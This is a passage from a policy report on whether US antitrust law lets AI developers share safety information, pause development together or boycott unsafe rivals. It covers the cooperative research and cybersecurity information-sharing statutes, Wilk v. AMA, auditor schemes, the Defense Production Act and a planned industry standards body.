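Woodward is considering updating the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could exchange technical information such as the signatures of known attacks. An updated version could help developers warn each other about jailbreaks or a rogue model. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the timing of releases or the pace of development. Courts may find such guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it.

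### Laws on research and information sharing

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies carry out joint research without it being judged illegal per se. Companies that notify the government of their venture also limit any damages to actual losses. The Act covers experiments, tests and the exchange of research information, so it would suit developers that wanted to design safety tests together.

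The Act wouldn't protect a boycott. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, apart from some that concern the venture's own output, so it wouldn't protect two developers that agreed not to sell model access to a third. It also excludes most agreements that stop a member from doing research with outsiders, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect the venture's confidential information. Felstead proposes an amendment for safety pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review, but it would not cover refusals to deal.

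The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. But a later section states that nothing in the Act permits price fixing, "boycotting" or the exchange of information about future competitive plans. Companies can therefore tell each other about an attack, but the Act doesn't let them agree to punish whoever failed to prevent it. The exemption is also temporary, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it.

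The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would cover "information or assistance" that companies provide to prevent, investigate or mitigate risks from frontier models. The act would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. A refusal to deal is neither information nor assistance, so a boycott would probably fall outside the exemption.

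Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for some of the information companies share to prevent others from copying their models. Its place in the annual defence bill is uncertain. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, although the headline says only that they sought one. The Senate voted on 14 July not to begin debate, and the House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lawmakers were still working on a final version after the November elections, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. No final text appears to have been public by early December.

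The proposal could still make separate refusals more effective. If Anthropic could safely tell its competitors who was behind a fraudulent account, each could decide on its own to block that customer. Agreeing with each other to block the customer would be much riskier.

### Can a professional code require refusal?

Han and colleagues imagine safe developers refusing to work with companies that don't follow the same professional principles. The American Medical Association once had a similar rule. Its code barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone whose treatments lacked a scientific basis. The association applied the rule to chiropractors, whom it called an "unscientific cult", and discouraged doctors from referring patients to them or working with them in hospitals.

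Five chiropractors sued the American Medical Association in 1976 over its boycott of their profession, and in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990) a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the boycott was illegal. The case is more encouraging for a safety boycott than the result suggests, because the courts applied the rule of reason and considered a defence based on patient care. The association had to show that its concern for scientific treatment was genuine and objectively reasonable, that this was the main motive for the boycott, and that it could not have met the concern in a way that restricted competition less. The defence failed partly because the association had no evidence that educating the public would have failed.

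AI researchers whose code forbade them to work for an unsafe developer might try the same defence. They would have to explain why publishing the developer's test results was not enough. A court elsewhere might also reject the defence because the Supreme Court refused, in the engineers' case, to accept public safety as a reason to restrain competition. A code that asked researchers to consider a developer's safety record, but let each of them decide whether to work there, would be much safer legally.

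### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for joint action is the coordinated pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under their plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every developer stops work on similar models. They describe four ways to organise this, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
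|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | Between the two above |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, if the developer only does what the law requires |

A pausing agreement needs a clear promise, a duty to tell the other developers about a failed test, a way to check that they have stopped training, and a penalty for any that haven't. Without these, each developer would worry that the others were still training in secret. But these terms also create what the Felstead article on pausing calls "the real quagmire". A plaintiff trying to prove an illegal agreement has to show that the companies made commitments to each other, and the contract, notices and inspection reports would all be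 evidence of that.

Boycotts have the same problem. Suppose three cloud companies agree to suspend any AI developer that fails a safety test. To trust each other, they might exchange lists of the developers they had suspended and agree to fine any company that kept serving one. Those records would help hold the boycott together, but they would also make it easier to prove. An informal understanding without records would still be illegal, and each company could cheat on it more easily.

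### Separate contracts with one auditor

The mutual auditor lets competitors avoid a direct contract, but they may still have an agreement with each other. In Alaga and Schuett's version, each developer promises the auditor that it will pause when another developer's model fails. One company's failure therefore reduces its competitors' output, much as it would under a direct contract. Felstead thinks independent auditors and objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for being judged under the rule of reason.

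A boycott organised through a common auditor would probably do worse in court. If every cloud company promised the auditor that it would drop any developer that failed an audit, a court could compare the auditor to Toys "R" Us, which assured each toy maker that the others would join its boycott.

Suppliers could reduce the risk by making no commitments to the auditor. Each could require its customers to pass an outside evaluation, and decide for itself which evaluation to accept and how to respond to a failure. The auditor would report the result to the customer's supplier but not reveal what other suppliers required. If several large suppliers independently adopted such terms, a careless developer would have few suppliers to buy from.

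But nothing would hold the suppliers to these terms. A supplier that dropped a customer would know that a competitor might quickly take the business. An enforceable agreement would solve this free-riding problem, but a company that wants to stay clear of antitrust law has to accept a less reliable sanction.

### Action that the government requires or supervises

Developers that stop work because a statute requires it aren't conspiring. Neither are suppliers that cut off a customer to comply with the law, as TSMC did when it stopped serving Huawei because of export rules. Congress could require cloud companies to suspend a developer that failed a mandatory test, and the companies wouldn't need an antitrust waiver to comply. The suspension would no longer be a private sanction, but requiring it would remove both the legal risk and the temptation to free ride.

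No such duty seems imminent. The proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, but requiring a company to report an incident would not permit others to boycott it.

The Defense Production Act already allows something close to the waiver that Amodei wants. Under the act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that carry out the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

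The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. A plan to exchange warnings might pass that test, but a boycott would be less likely to, because the government could act against the developer directly. The administration also seems unlikely to sponsor a slowdown. Trump responded to the September proposals by calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware.

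### The planned standards body

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning appears not to have begun work by early December. It would have no legal power over outsiders such as SpaceXAI.

A 2004 amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government can limit damages to actual losses. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, and offer due process and appeals. A body controlled by three large developers might not qualify. The protection also covers only the body itself, not companies that use its standards to organise a boycott.

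FINRA, the companies' reported model, works under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows why that supervision matters. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms that weren't members, and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held that the cutoff would have been illegal per se without the securities laws. Those laws let the exchange impose some discipline on the market, but not cut off outsiders without notice or a hearing.

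A state could give an AI standards body official powers, but it would have to supervise how the body used them. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. Most of the complaints behind the letters were about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law, because competitors controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it. An AI authority run by leading developers would face the same objection if it ordered cloud companies to drop a cheaper rival.
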